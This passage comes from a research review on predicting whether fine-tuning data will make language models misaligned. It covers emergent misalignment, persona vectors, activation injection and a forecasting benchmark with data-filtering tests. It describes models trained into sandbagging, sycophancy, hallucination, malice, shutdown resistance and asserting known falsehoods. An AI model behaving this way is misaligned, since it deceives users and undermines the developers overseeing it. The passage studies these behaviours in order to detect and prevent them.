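| Model | Seed | Last safe update | Task learned by then (%) |
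|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100 | 8 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 200 | 8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 200 | 12 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 100 | 24 | 96.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 200 | 28 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 200 | 32 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 200 | 36 | 98.5 |

Stopping at these points would have avoided detectable misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the task learning. Because misalignment appears only after a delay, short trials are unreliable. A trial that ended after 8 updates, a fifth of the run, would have detected no misalignment in any of the seven cases, and one that ended after 20 would have reached the harmful stage in only three.

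A trial can also fail by measuring the wrong behaviour. GPT-4o scored 50.0% on a deception test after training on secure code, but 26.9% after training on insecure code. Its refusal rate on harmful requests differed much less, at 99.0% and 98.1% respectively. A developer who tracked only "I" and "Sure" would probably have missed the change.

Early stopping is more work than it looks in the table. The researchers identified the safe versions after the runs had finished, but a developer would have to test each version as it was saved. Testing eight saved versions of two models takes 11,520 completions per run. Most developers also have no clean copy of their dataset for comparison, though they could use the original model instead. Watching for a sudden internal change doesn't help either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tracked gradient sizes and the directions of LoRA updates, and neither gave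 a consistent warning that misalignment was about to begin.

Early stopping works only if the model learns the task before it becomes misaligned. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after learning 38.6% of the task. No run could be stopped early enough to avoid this and still keep 90% of the task learning. A short trial would be more informative here, because the harm comes early. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the results differ from those for insecure code because reckless medical advice is much closer to the test's questions about harm and safety.

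Training for longer than the trial run is also risky. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) suppresses misalignment by constraining some of a model's internal features during fine-tuning. This worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued, so a trial covering the whole first epoch would not have shown this.

Schreiber and Goldstein could not stop early in this way with GPT-4o, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave them only the finished version. They instead lowered the learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. They tried only one reduced rate, and each further attempt would have required another complete run.

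## Persona vectors and activation injection

Nearly all the scores described so far concern refusal. But fine-tuning can also lead a model to flatter users or invent facts while it still refuses every harmful request. Researchers try to predict such changes by looking for the direction in activation space associated with each trait, then measuring how far the training data's activations lie along it.

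The best-known version comes from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which focuses on sycophancy, hallucination (making up facts) and malice (called "evil" in the paper). A persona vector is the direction for one such trait.

### How to extract a vector and score a dataset

The extraction starts from the trait's name and a description in plain language. An automated pipeline uses them to write prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite. The model answers both kinds, and a subtraction gives the vector for each layer:

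v = average activation on answers with the trait − average activation on answers without it

The researchers check the vector by steering, which means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes. Steering with the evil vector made the model talk about unethical acts, the sycophancy vector made it flatter the user, and the hallucination vector made it invent information. So the vectors influence these traits rather than just correlating with them.

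To score a dataset of n examples, let xᵢ be a prompt, yᵢ the training answer and ŷᵢ the answer that the model gives before fine-tuning. If h(x, y) is the average activation over an answer y to a prompt x, then

projection difference = (1/n) Σᵢ [ h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ) ] · v / ‖v‖

Here is an invented example with only two activations per answer and v = (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Prompt | Training answer | Model's own answer | Difference | Projection |
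|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 3.0 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) | 1.2 |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (3, 1) | (0, −1) | −0.6 |

For prompt 1, the projection is (4 × 3 + 3 × 1)/5 = 3.0. The three projections average 1.2, so training on this dataset should strengthen the trait. This average has no natural unit, so a developer has to calibrate it against earlier fine-tuning runs, as with the scores for harmful data.

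Subtracting the model's own answer matters because some prompts draw out a trait from almost any model. If someone asks for praise of a poem and the model already praises it as effusively as the training answer does, training on that answer teaches the model little. The subtraction also makes the score slower to compute, because the model has to answer every prompt.

### Projection difference against fine-tuned models

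Anthropic tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers built a range of datasets that instil bad traits, some of them indirectly. One contained GSM8K problems with wrong solutions, and models trained on it became malicious, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. For each dataset, they compared the projection difference before fine-tuning with a score for the trait afterwards. They report that the difference predicted well which datasets would produce which traits.

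They also found a strong correlation between how much a model expressed a trait and how far its activations moved along the trait's vector during fine-tuning. Developers can use this movement to monitor a run, but they can't measure it until training has begun.

Datasets built to corrupt a model differ a lot, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with language models. The researchers fine-tuned models on the samples with the highest projection difference, the samples with the lowest, and a random control set. Compared with random samples, those with the highest difference strengthened the trait, and those with the lowest typically weakened it. The pattern held after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining high-scoring samples were hard to spot by eye. Requests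 for romantic role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions that should have prompted a request for details encouraged hallucination.

Like most tests of the scores for harmful data, this one shows little about training on a whole ordinary dataset. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) projects the data from every stage of a model's training onto a sycophancy direction. It treats a high projection as only suggestive evidence that a dataset strengthens sycophancy.

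### When two datasets score the same and one does more harm

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, give a reason for that caution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness, and projected the data onto eight persona vectors. The projections for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism rose with the level of wrongness, as did misalignment after fine-tuning. With the mathematics data, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the worst. The vectors would therefore have ranked these datasets well by how much misalignment they caused.

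A second experiment separated the falsehood of training data from the damage it does. The researchers took 12 recent events whose true outcome the model strongly preferred and wrote two datasets for each, both asserting the same false outcome. For the first, they instructed a model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the second, they instructed it to describe a world in which the false outcome had happened, including the consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

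The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet the two kinds had similar projections on all eight vectors. Both had higher projections than matched datasets with the true outcome, mainly on the hallucination vector. The projections therefore distinguished false data from true data but did not show which kind of false data would cause more misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues subtracted the projections of the matched true datasets instead of those of the model's own answers, so Anthropic's exact score remains untested on these data.

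Misalignment did correlate with how firmly the model still believed the true outcome after training, as measured by a truthfulness probe. For the first kind of dataset, the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another. The researchers think that training a model to assert what it does not believe makes it inconsistent in a way that spreads. But this measurement can also be made only after training.

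One promising measurement uses only the original model. The experiment with five levels of wrongness used multiple-choice questions to measure how much probability this model gave to answers like those in the training data. The lower that probability, the more misaligned the model became after training, with correlations above 0.8 in all four subjects on the main test. But each correlation rests on only a handful of datasets, and the measurement could not have separated the two datasets about the same event, because the model's probabilities before training were the same for both.

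The training method can also matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Drake and Eberstadt's finding that LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code moved a 32-billion-parameter model towards a misaligned persona, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. The projection difference would be the same for both runs.

### Injecting the data instead of training on them

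A developer who uses persona vectors has to decide in advance which traits to worry about. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, propose a method that avoids this, called Manipulating Data Features (MDF). It adds a summary of the dataset to the activations of the original model, which then answers whatever test questions the developer chooses. The summary for layer l is the average activation at the last token of each training example:

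h̄ₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ hₗ(xᵢ)

While the model reads a test question, MDF replaces its activation aₗ with

ãₗ = aₗ + α h̄ₗ

in every layer, where α sets the strength of the injection. The hope is that this imitates the effect of fine-tuning without changing any weights.

The first test concerned preferences. The training data were number sequences and other innocuous answers from a model told to love, for example, pandas or Ronald Reagan. The researchers had filtered out anything that seemed related to the preference, but training on such data can still pass the preference on, an effect called subliminal learning. They then asked each model for its favourite animal, leader or place. The table shows the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target.

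| Target | Before | MDF forecast | After fine-tuning | Forecast change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| New York | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 | +7.2 | −72.4 |

The forecasts for pandas and the United Kingdom were good. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast had the wrong direction. On average, the forecasts were off by 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46.0 for always predicting no change. However, the forecast changes were in the same order as the actual ones, which would happen by chance one time in 24. Injecting random vectors gave rates below 2% for every target, so the content of the summary matters.

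New York may be a special case, because fine-tuning on comparison data without the bias also nearly eliminated the preference, leaving it at 0.8%. Fine-tuning on the biased data left it at 3.4%, so the biased data may have raised the preference, as MDF predicted, while fine-tuning itself lowered it much more. A developer still needs to know the final rate, and here the forecast was wrong by almost 80 points.

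Performance on a larger model was similar. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MDF forecast a panda preference of 23.2%, and fine-tuning produced 63.4%.

Wang and colleagues also tried to forecast safety. They gave Qwen3-14B 200 attack prompts, ten times each, and a classifier judged 40.75% of the answers unsafe before fine-tuning. The two instruction datasets each contained 100 harmless Alpaca examples, and the two code datasets each contained 6,000 examples.

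| Fine-tuning data | MDF forecast (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that touch on safety | 47.25 | 41.85 |
| Instructions that do not | 52.10 | 44.85 |
| Secure code | 45.05 | 47.85 |
| Insecure code | 44.85 | 45.40 |

MDF correctly predicted a rise in all four cases. It also correctly predicted which dataset in each pair would do more damage, including the surprising case where secure code did more than insecure code. But it ranked both instruction datasets as riskier than both code datasets, when the reverse was true. Its average error was 4.0 points, barely better than the 4.2 points from always predicting no change.

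### The choice of injection strength

The size of an MDF forecast depends on the strength α, and Wang and colleagues had no independent way to set it. They tried strengths from 0 to 8 and selected "the best result". According to an appendix, they looked for the strength that brought out the behaviour most while the model still wrote coherently. The next table shows the unsafe rates (in per cent) at different strengths for the two instruction datasets.

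| Dataset | α = −2 | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touches on safety | 48.00 | 46.00 | 40.75 | 43.25 | 47.25 | 0.50 | 41.85 |
| Does not | 40.35 | 41.00 | 40.75 | 46.90 | 52.10 | 1.10 | 44.85 |

The published forecasts use α = 2, although α = 1 would have been closer both times. This suggests that the researchers did not commit the more serious fault of tuning the strength to match the fine-tuned models. But their rule, which looks for the strongest expression of a behaviour, biases the forecasts upwards. Because the range of strengths starts at zero, the result should never be lower than the original rate, so the method could not have forecast the collapse of the New York preference.

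Activation injection also fails to produce large changes. At α = 3, the unsafe rate falls to almost zero because the model starts to produce repetitive nonsense. With 4 to 256 of the Reagan examples, no injection strength tested raised the preference above 21.4%, compared with 98.4% after fine-tuning.

For the dataset that touches on safety, subtracting the summary (using negative strengths) made the model unsafe at least as often as adding it did. Some of the predicted rise in unsafe behavior may therefore come from disturbing the model's activations in general rather than from anything the model would learn from the data.

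In the preference results, the researchers counted a forecast as a failure and recorded it as 0% if it differed from the original rate by less than a threshold, which varied between models and tasks. Anyone using MDF as an alarm would have to choose both this threshold and α before knowing the outcome, and nobody has tested MDF with both fixed in advance.

On one GPU, MDF took about 450 seconds for each of two datasets on Qwen3-14B, or 18% and 27% of the 2,519 and 1,708 seconds that LoRA fine-tuning took. On Gemma-3-12B, it took 10% and 12% of the fine-tuning time. A developer could instead spend the same time on a trial run, which doesn't require choosing an injection strength. MDF has an advantage when a developer is considering many large datasets, because as few as four examples from the Reagan dataset produced a rise in the right direction. But every example in that dataset came from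 the biased model, and the researchers expect mixed data to be harder.

### Preference data and the features of answers

Each prompt in DPO data has a chosen and a rejected answer, and the differences between them show what training will reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use these differences to forecast what a model will learn. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts, such as religious scripture or a stock refusal.

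The researchers sort related features into groups, and examples with similar answers into clusters. For example i and feature group m, they compute

uᵢₘ = share of the group's features active in the chosen answer − share active in the rejected answer

They then subtract the average of uᵢₘ outside a cluster from the average inside it. A positive result means DPO should make the concept more common in the model's answers on this kind of topic.

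They tested the method by training Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the post-training data released with Olmo 3. Across feature groups, the predicted changes explained 90% of the variation in the changes observed after DPO (R² = 0.9). A second version, which starts from clusters of similar prompts, reached an R² of 0.58. Those clusters often make up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to affect the model noticeably.

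Some of the forecasts concerned safety and honesty. The first version found examples in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, and the model did become easier to jailbreak after DPO. So did three other models of up to 70 billion parameters. The second version found that the data rewarded sycophantic answers to questions about speculative physics. After DPO, the model was more likely to adopt a user's doubtful physics without correcting it, although its already high scores on general sycophancy tests changed only slightly. A developer who had tested only general sycophancy would probably have missed this change.

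These are the strongest forecasts in this area, but the R² values measure changes in features on prompts from Dolci itself, for one model and one dataset, not changes in a refusal or honesty score. Bhalla and colleagues also present the behaviours as some of their most interesting findings and do not list every behaviour they predicted, so the method's rate of false alarms is unknown.

### Predicting which answers will go wrong

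Emergent misalignment varies from question to question. One Qwen model fine-tuned on insecure code had an average harmlessness score of 74 out of 100 on one version of a question about making money quickly, and almost 100 on several other questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict this variation.

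They ran each test question through the original model and measured its activations along 150 random directions. They then fit a regression to predict the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers from the squares of these measurements. On questions left out of the regression, it explained 22% to 52% of the variation. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average.

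The regression uses activations from the model before fine-tuning, but it is fitted to harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model. A developer would therefore need to fine-tune the model and test it on some questions before predicting its scores on the rest. The regression might also work for a model fine-tuned on different data, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this. They also point out that the original activations can't fully explain which questions the model goes wrong on, since those questions change with the fine-tuning dataset.

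Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a simpler way to save on testing. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one subject, such as medicine or law, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others. The two rates fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new subject) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(rate in the training subject)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. When they fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. For sycophancy, the two rates were nearly equal. A model that flatters users on 60% of legal questions will probably flatter them on about 60% of financial ones.

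This too requires a fine-tuned model, because the calculation starts from the rate in the training subject. The line for unsafe advice also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning only the last three layers produced less unsafe advice in other subjects for the same rate of unsafe advice in the training subject.

### Which forms of dishonesty researchers have tested

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of values: 66 from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its models. They include aspects of honesty beyond avoiding flattery and invented facts, such as admitting uncertainty, criticising creative work honestly, avoiding answers that are technically true but misleading, and not feigning ignorance when withholding information.

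The researchers trained four base models on one value at a time, with either DPO or supervised fine-tuning, and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the other values. If adherence to a value goes from a to a′, the effect is

G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a) for a rise, or (a′ − a)/a for a fall

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, since it closes half the remaining gap, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives −0.5. The forecast of G used the cosine similarity between two vectors, one for each value, computed much like persona vectors.

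The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. If the data are roughly normal, a method with a correlation of 0.45 puts a random pair of effects in the right order about 65% of the time. A similarity measure could reach at most about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions while the effects of training are not.

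Liu and colleagues also used the vectors to predict how firmly a model would keep to its training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a message that violated those values into the model's side of a conversation. Models trained on sets with more similar vectors were more likely to return to their values afterwards (rank correlation 0.43). This tested resistance to a hostile conversation, and nobody has shown that the same measure predicts resistance to fine-tuning.

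The correlations pool all the values, so they don't show how well the method works for honesty in particular. The training data taught desirable values, but a developer is more likely to worry about a dataset that accidentally teaches bad habits.

None of these studies forecasts deliberate underperformance, or separately forecasts whether a model will claim to have finished work it has not done, the behaviour that OpenAI tried to train out of GPT-5. They also don't forecast whether a model will retain special honesty training, since they measure how far a trait grows or a value spreads in models without such training. To forecast retention, a developer could extract a vector for admitting failure, score a range of benign datasets with it, and compare the scores with how often the model still admits failure after training on each one.

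## Forecasts by language models that read the training data

Persona vectors and the activation injection of Wang and colleagues require access to a model's activations, so a customer who fine-tunes a proprietary model through a company's service can't use them. But the customer has the training data, and can ask a language model to read it and predict its effect on the model. In September 2026, Chen and colleagues used AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions with known answers, to test how well this works.

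### The benchmark

For each question, the forecaster predicts whether fine-tuning one of 17 models on one of 32 datasets will increase one of 16 failure modes. The failure modes include sycophancy, hallucination, resistance to being shut down, and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

Ten of the datasets each teach one failure in one field. In the finance dataset, the assistant makes confident predictions without caveats, and in the coding dataset it plays down its ability and gives half-developed solutions. GPT-4o wrote these answers, and GPT-5 kept only those that contained the failure but a safety reviewer would probably not flag. Six other datasets contain verified answers on harmless subjects such as astronomy and law. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and bad examples make up 0% to 50% of the data.

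For each failure mode, the models answered 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer out of four. In one question, a user suggests that putting all their savings into high-risk investments is a bold and smart move, and the misaligned answer praises the user's instinct. Chen and colleagues discarded any question on which one of three leading models chose the misaligned answer more than 20% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the target models chose the misaligned answer only about 3% of the time.

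A failure counts as having emerged if it passes two tests. The rate of misaligned answers must rise consistently across the 200 questions, according to a Wilcoxon test (p < 0.05) that compares each question before and after fine-tuning. The average rise must also exceed

τ = μ + Kσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same model's rises after fine-tuning on the six harmless datasets. Chen and colleagues chose K for each model so that no more than about 5% of harmless results would pass.

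Suppose, with invented numbers, that the six harmless datasets raise a model's sycophancy by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points. Then μ is 0.3 and σ is 0.14, and with K = 3 the threshold is 0.72 points. A one-point rise would count as a failure, but a 0.6-point rise would not, however consistent it was. Thresholds can be so low that about 15% of the failures counted, excluding those from the harmless datasets, involved a rise of less than one point.

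The test set pairs the five most capable target models with nine datasets that the forecasters had not trained on. The forecasters could learn only from the 12 weaker models and other datasets, like a developer who has results for old models and must judge new data for a new one. The researchers ran 27 of the 45 possible combinations, which gave 426 test questions. The failure emerged in 22% of those questions.

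### Asking a language model directly

In the simplest method, a language model reads 100 training examples, a definition of the failure mode with ten sample questions, a description of the target model, and the rule for deciding whether the failure has emerged. It then estimates the probability that the failure will emerge. Chen and colleagues tried this with 17 frontier models, whose AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.653, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had balanced accuracies of 48.8% and 51.0%, about the same as guessing. Showing two of the models up to 350 examples did not help.

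These models had only a verbal description of the emergence rule, without the value of τ, and no record of how often each failure had emerged before. They may do better on other versions of the task. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a frontier model identified an effect of deliberately surprising datasets in 86% of trials, compared with 63% for machine-learning researchers and 50% for guessing.

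A target model might forecast its own behaviour better than an outsider could, since it could have information that outsiders lack about how its weights would respond. Chen and colleagues gave each target model the same prompt about itself, and the AUROC was 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. The target models are weaker than the frontier models, so they may be poor forecasters in general. To separate self-knowledge from forecasting skill, a tester would have to compare each model with an equally informed outsider, the standard that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) attributes to Binder and colleagues.

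Self-forecasting may also be less accurate here than in earlier work. A model can predict its current answer to a question by working it out internally, but it can't work out the answer it would give with weights it doesn't have yet. According to *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), training models to predict themselves makes them much better at predicting one of their own tendencies, but it also changes that tendency.

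Training a separate forecaster on past results worked better. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines, on the training questions and their outcomes, which raised its AUROC from 0.553 to 0.682. Training it on the written reasoning behind its good forecasts gave 0.542.

That comparison puts reasoning at a disadvantage. Inkling tended to underestimate the chance of failure, so it produced acceptable reasoning for 87% of the cases where no failure emerged but only 34% of those where one did. Failures therefore made up 12% of the resulting training set instead of about 25%, which would teach any model to underestimate the chance of failure further.

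Still, the same pattern has appeared elsewhere. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), training GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of past research ideas raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%, while training it on its own reasoning left its accuracy at about 48%. Past outcomes don't always help, though. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), small models trained to continue the curves of partly finished training runs matched the best language models at predicting loss, but not at predicting rewards in reinforcement learning.

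### Borrowing results from weaker models

If other developers have already fine-tuned models on the same data, a forecaster can use their results. Chen and colleagues call this weak-model transfer. They gave three frontier models a table of how weaker models had changed after training on the dataset. The table raised the frontier models' AUROCs from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. Most of the gain came from the first weaker model in the table, and adding more than about seven brought no further improvement.

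So a developer might get a useful warning by fine-tuning one small, cheap model before a large one. The developer would have to do this for every candidate dataset, and the table has no results for data that nobody has used.

### The decomposed forecaster

The most accurate method needs no earlier results on the dataset in question. Chen and colleagues call it the decomposed forecaster because it breaks the problem into four numbers:

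- α is the failure mode's base rate, or how often it emerged in the training runs.
- γ is a rating of how strongly and deliberately the dataset pushes towards the failure mode.
- B is the dataset's highest γ for any failure mode.
- b is how often the target model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning.

To produce γ, GPT-5 first audits the dataset. It can draw random examples, search for phrases and count words, and it usually reads 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples. It then writes a report of at most 200 words. In its report on a dataset of sycophantic business advice, GPT-5 estimated that nearly all the answers endorsed the user's premise and that 60% to 70% approved of risky or ethically doubtful tactics. GPT-5 writes each report without information about which model or failure mode the forecast concerns, so the same report is used for all of them.

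Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report, some of the examples and the definition of one failure mode, and gives a rating from 0 to 100. γ is the average of five such ratings. B is the highest γ across failure modes, chosen to allow for emergent misalignment. Across datasets, B correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure modes that emerged.

Logistic regression turns the four numbers into a probability p. Each number is first standardised, by subtracting its average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The fitted equation is

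log( p / (1 − p) ) = −1.97 + 0.96α − 0.50γ + 2.40B − 0.19b

If all four numbers are average, p is 12%. The table shows how the forecast changes with the dataset and the failure mode when b is average.

| Dataset ratings (γ and B) | Failure mode's base rate (α) | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 12% |
| One standard deviation above average | Average | 48% |
| One standard deviation above average | One above | 71% |
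| One standard deviation above average | One below | 26% |
| One standard deviation below average | One above | 5% |

γ and B nearly always rise together (their correlation is 0.97), and their combined weight is positive, so the negative weight on γ doesn't mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely. Refitting the equation without γ gives equally accurate forecasts.

The next table compares the methods. A dash means that the researchers give no figure in the text for that method.

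| Method | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Target model forecasts itself | 0.448 | – |
| Always forecasting 22% | 0.5 | 0.173 |
| Frontier models asked directly | 0.48–0.65 | – |
| Inkling, no extra training | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, trained on its own reasoning | 0.542 | 0.177 |
| Inkling, trained on outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Frontier models with weaker models' results | 0.72–0.76 | – |
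| GPT-5.6 Sol given α, γ, B and b | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The decomposed forecaster has a Brier score of 0.134. Always forecasting the 22% base rate would score about 0.173, so the forecaster reduces the error by 23%. Its error is 12% lower than that of a forecaster that uses only how often each failure mode emerges, which scores 0.153. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, but that is a weak baseline because low scores are easy to get when events are rare.

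GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities were poor, with a worse Brier score than a constant forecast. Fitting an equation to past outcomes corrects the probabilities and takes hardly any computation.

The forecaster's balanced accuracy was 69.7%. If it is equally accurate on harmful and harmless cases, and 22% of cases are harmful, then only about 40% of its warnings would be correct, and about 11% of the cases it cleared would turn out to be harmful. That would be accurate enough to decide which runs to test further, but a developer who rejected every flagged dataset would discard many harmless ones.

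The exact accuracy is also uncertain. The published standard error gives an AUROC range of 0.774 to 0.827. This range assumes that the 426 questions are independent, but they come from only 27 fine-tuning runs, and six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

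### How much each signal contributes

Chen and colleagues found that the choice of training dataset explained 33% of the variation in training outcomes, the choice of model 19%, and the failure mode 8%. The other 40% came from particular combinations of model and dataset, and from noise. A forecast based only on each dataset's average harmfulness would therefore leave most of the variation unexplained.

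They also refitted the equation with some of the signals left out. The last column of the table shows how well each version ranks cases that share a failure mode, which is the comparison that matters when choosing between datasets. These versions use slightly less training data than the main one, so the full equation scores 0.797 here instead of 0.801.

| Signals used | AUROC, all cases | AUROC within a failure mode |
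|---|---|---|
| b | 0.410 | – |
| B | 0.688 | – |
| α | 0.713 | 0.500 |
| γ | 0.717 | – |
| γ, B and b | 0.655 | – |
| α and b | 0.736 | 0.700 |
| α, B and b | 0.802 | 0.800 |
| α, γ, B and b | 0.797 | 0.792 |

Leaving out α worsens the forecasts most. α alone predicts better than every frontier model that forecast directly, even though it is the same for every dataset. For that reason, it can't help a developer choose between datasets, and within a failure mode it does no better than guessing. The ratings of the data raise the AUROC within a failure mode from 0.700 to about 0.800.

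γ alone also beats the frontier models, which had read examples from the same datasets. The difference may come from the question. Gemini only had to rate how deliberately the data pushed towards a failure, while the frontier models had to judge the data, the model and an unfamiliar statistical rule all at once.

The untrained model's failure rate, b, predicts poorly alone. Its AUROC of 0.410 is worse than guessing, and reversing its order would give only 0.590. It is more useful once the failure mode is known, when the AUROC rises from 0.500 to 0.700. Within a failure mode, models that started with a lower rate were more likely to get worse by the benchmark's measure. Chen and colleagues think this is largely because the benchmark subtracts the starting rate to calculate the rise, so a higher starting rate makes the measured rise smaller. They rule out a ceiling effect because the starting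 rates were only about 3%. The effect is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between runs on the same dataset.

Chen and colleagues describe b as the closest substitute for activation injection that they could compute on proprietary models. It is a poor substitute because it doesn't depend on the training data, so its low score is weak evidence about activation injection.

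The other three signals don't depend on the target model, so for a given dataset and failure mode, the forecasts for two models can differ only through b, which has a small weight. In effect, the decomposed forecaster estimates how dangerous a dataset is to models in general. It would be unlikely to predict when the same data will harm one model but not another.

The method takes little compute to apply. Each dataset needs one audit, which takes 80 ratings to cover all 16 failure modes. Measuring b takes 64,000 multiple-choice answers from each new model, but a developer could omit b and still get an AUROC of 0.782. Estimating α and the equation's weights took more compute because it required 154 fine-tuning runs. Other developers can reuse those estimates only if their training methods and failure modes are similar.

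### Using forecasts to filter the data

A forecast could also help clean a dataset. In Chen and colleagues' procedure, the forecaster first lists the failure modes that the dataset seems likely to cause and gives its reasons. A language model then checks each example against the list and removes any that show one of the failures. The two steps repeat until the forecast for every failure mode is no higher than it is for harmless data.

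The researchers first tried the removal step on a known mixture of 500 harmless examples, 250 examples of sycophantic business advice and 250 of sandbagged coding help. Without the forecast, the language model caught 2% of the sandbagging examples. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and adding the forecast raised it to 21%, so most of the sandbagging examples still remained.

They then filtered 1,000 real UltraChat conversations, all of which had passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning data, and removed 244. As a control, they removed 244 at random instead. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning on each version of the data added to the rate of misaligned answers, averaged over 15 failure modes, with any fall counted as zero.

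| Model | All 1,000 examples | 244 removed by forecast | 244 removed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

Filtering by forecast worked better than random removal for two of the models and worse for GPT-4.1. A second filtered version of the data gave the same result for GPT-4.1, and the researchers can't explain why. On a fourth model, Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuning had almost no effect with any version of the data. Filtering had a larger effect when there was more to remove. After the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic, filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% on Qwen3.5-4B and 59% on Nemotron.

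To see whether the benefit extended beyond multiple-choice questions, they used Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. In each audit, GPT-5.5 talked with a version of GPT-4.1 for up to 30 turns, then rated from 1 to 10 how concerning its behaviour was. Each version went through 1,500 audits. The original model averaged 2.82, the one fine-tuned on all the data 2.95, and the one fine-tuned on the filtered data 2.91. The last two averages are too close to distinguish, so the filtered version was better only than one trained on a random half of the data, which averaged 3.04.

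Chen and colleagues suggest several explanations. The forecaster judges whole datasets, while filtering requires judging individual examples. It was also trained on outcomes from multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. A simpler explanation is that there was almost nothing to find, since filtering had lowered GPT-4.1's rate of misaligned answers by only 0.11 points, well below the half-point shift that the researchers consider too small to matter. The audits therefore don't rule out a benefit for data with more serious problems, such as the sycophantic mixture.

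Conversation length may also matter. In audits of up to 10 turns, the filtered version scored slightly worse than the unfiltered one, though these audits covered the versions unevenly. If short conversations don't reveal what a model has learned, a developer would need long, expensive audits to check a forecast.

### New failures and lost refusals

Choosing a misaligned answer from a list is only a proxy for misbehaving. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) find that even when models write freely, measured rates of emergent misalignment depend on the test questions, the judge and the cutoff for counting an answer as misaligned. They also warn that such tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. Multiple-choice tests could have the same problem, because a model that could no longer follow the questions and guessed would choose the misaligned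 answer 25% of the time, up from about 3%. The threshold τ corrects for this only if the harmless datasets reduce the model's ability by the same amount.

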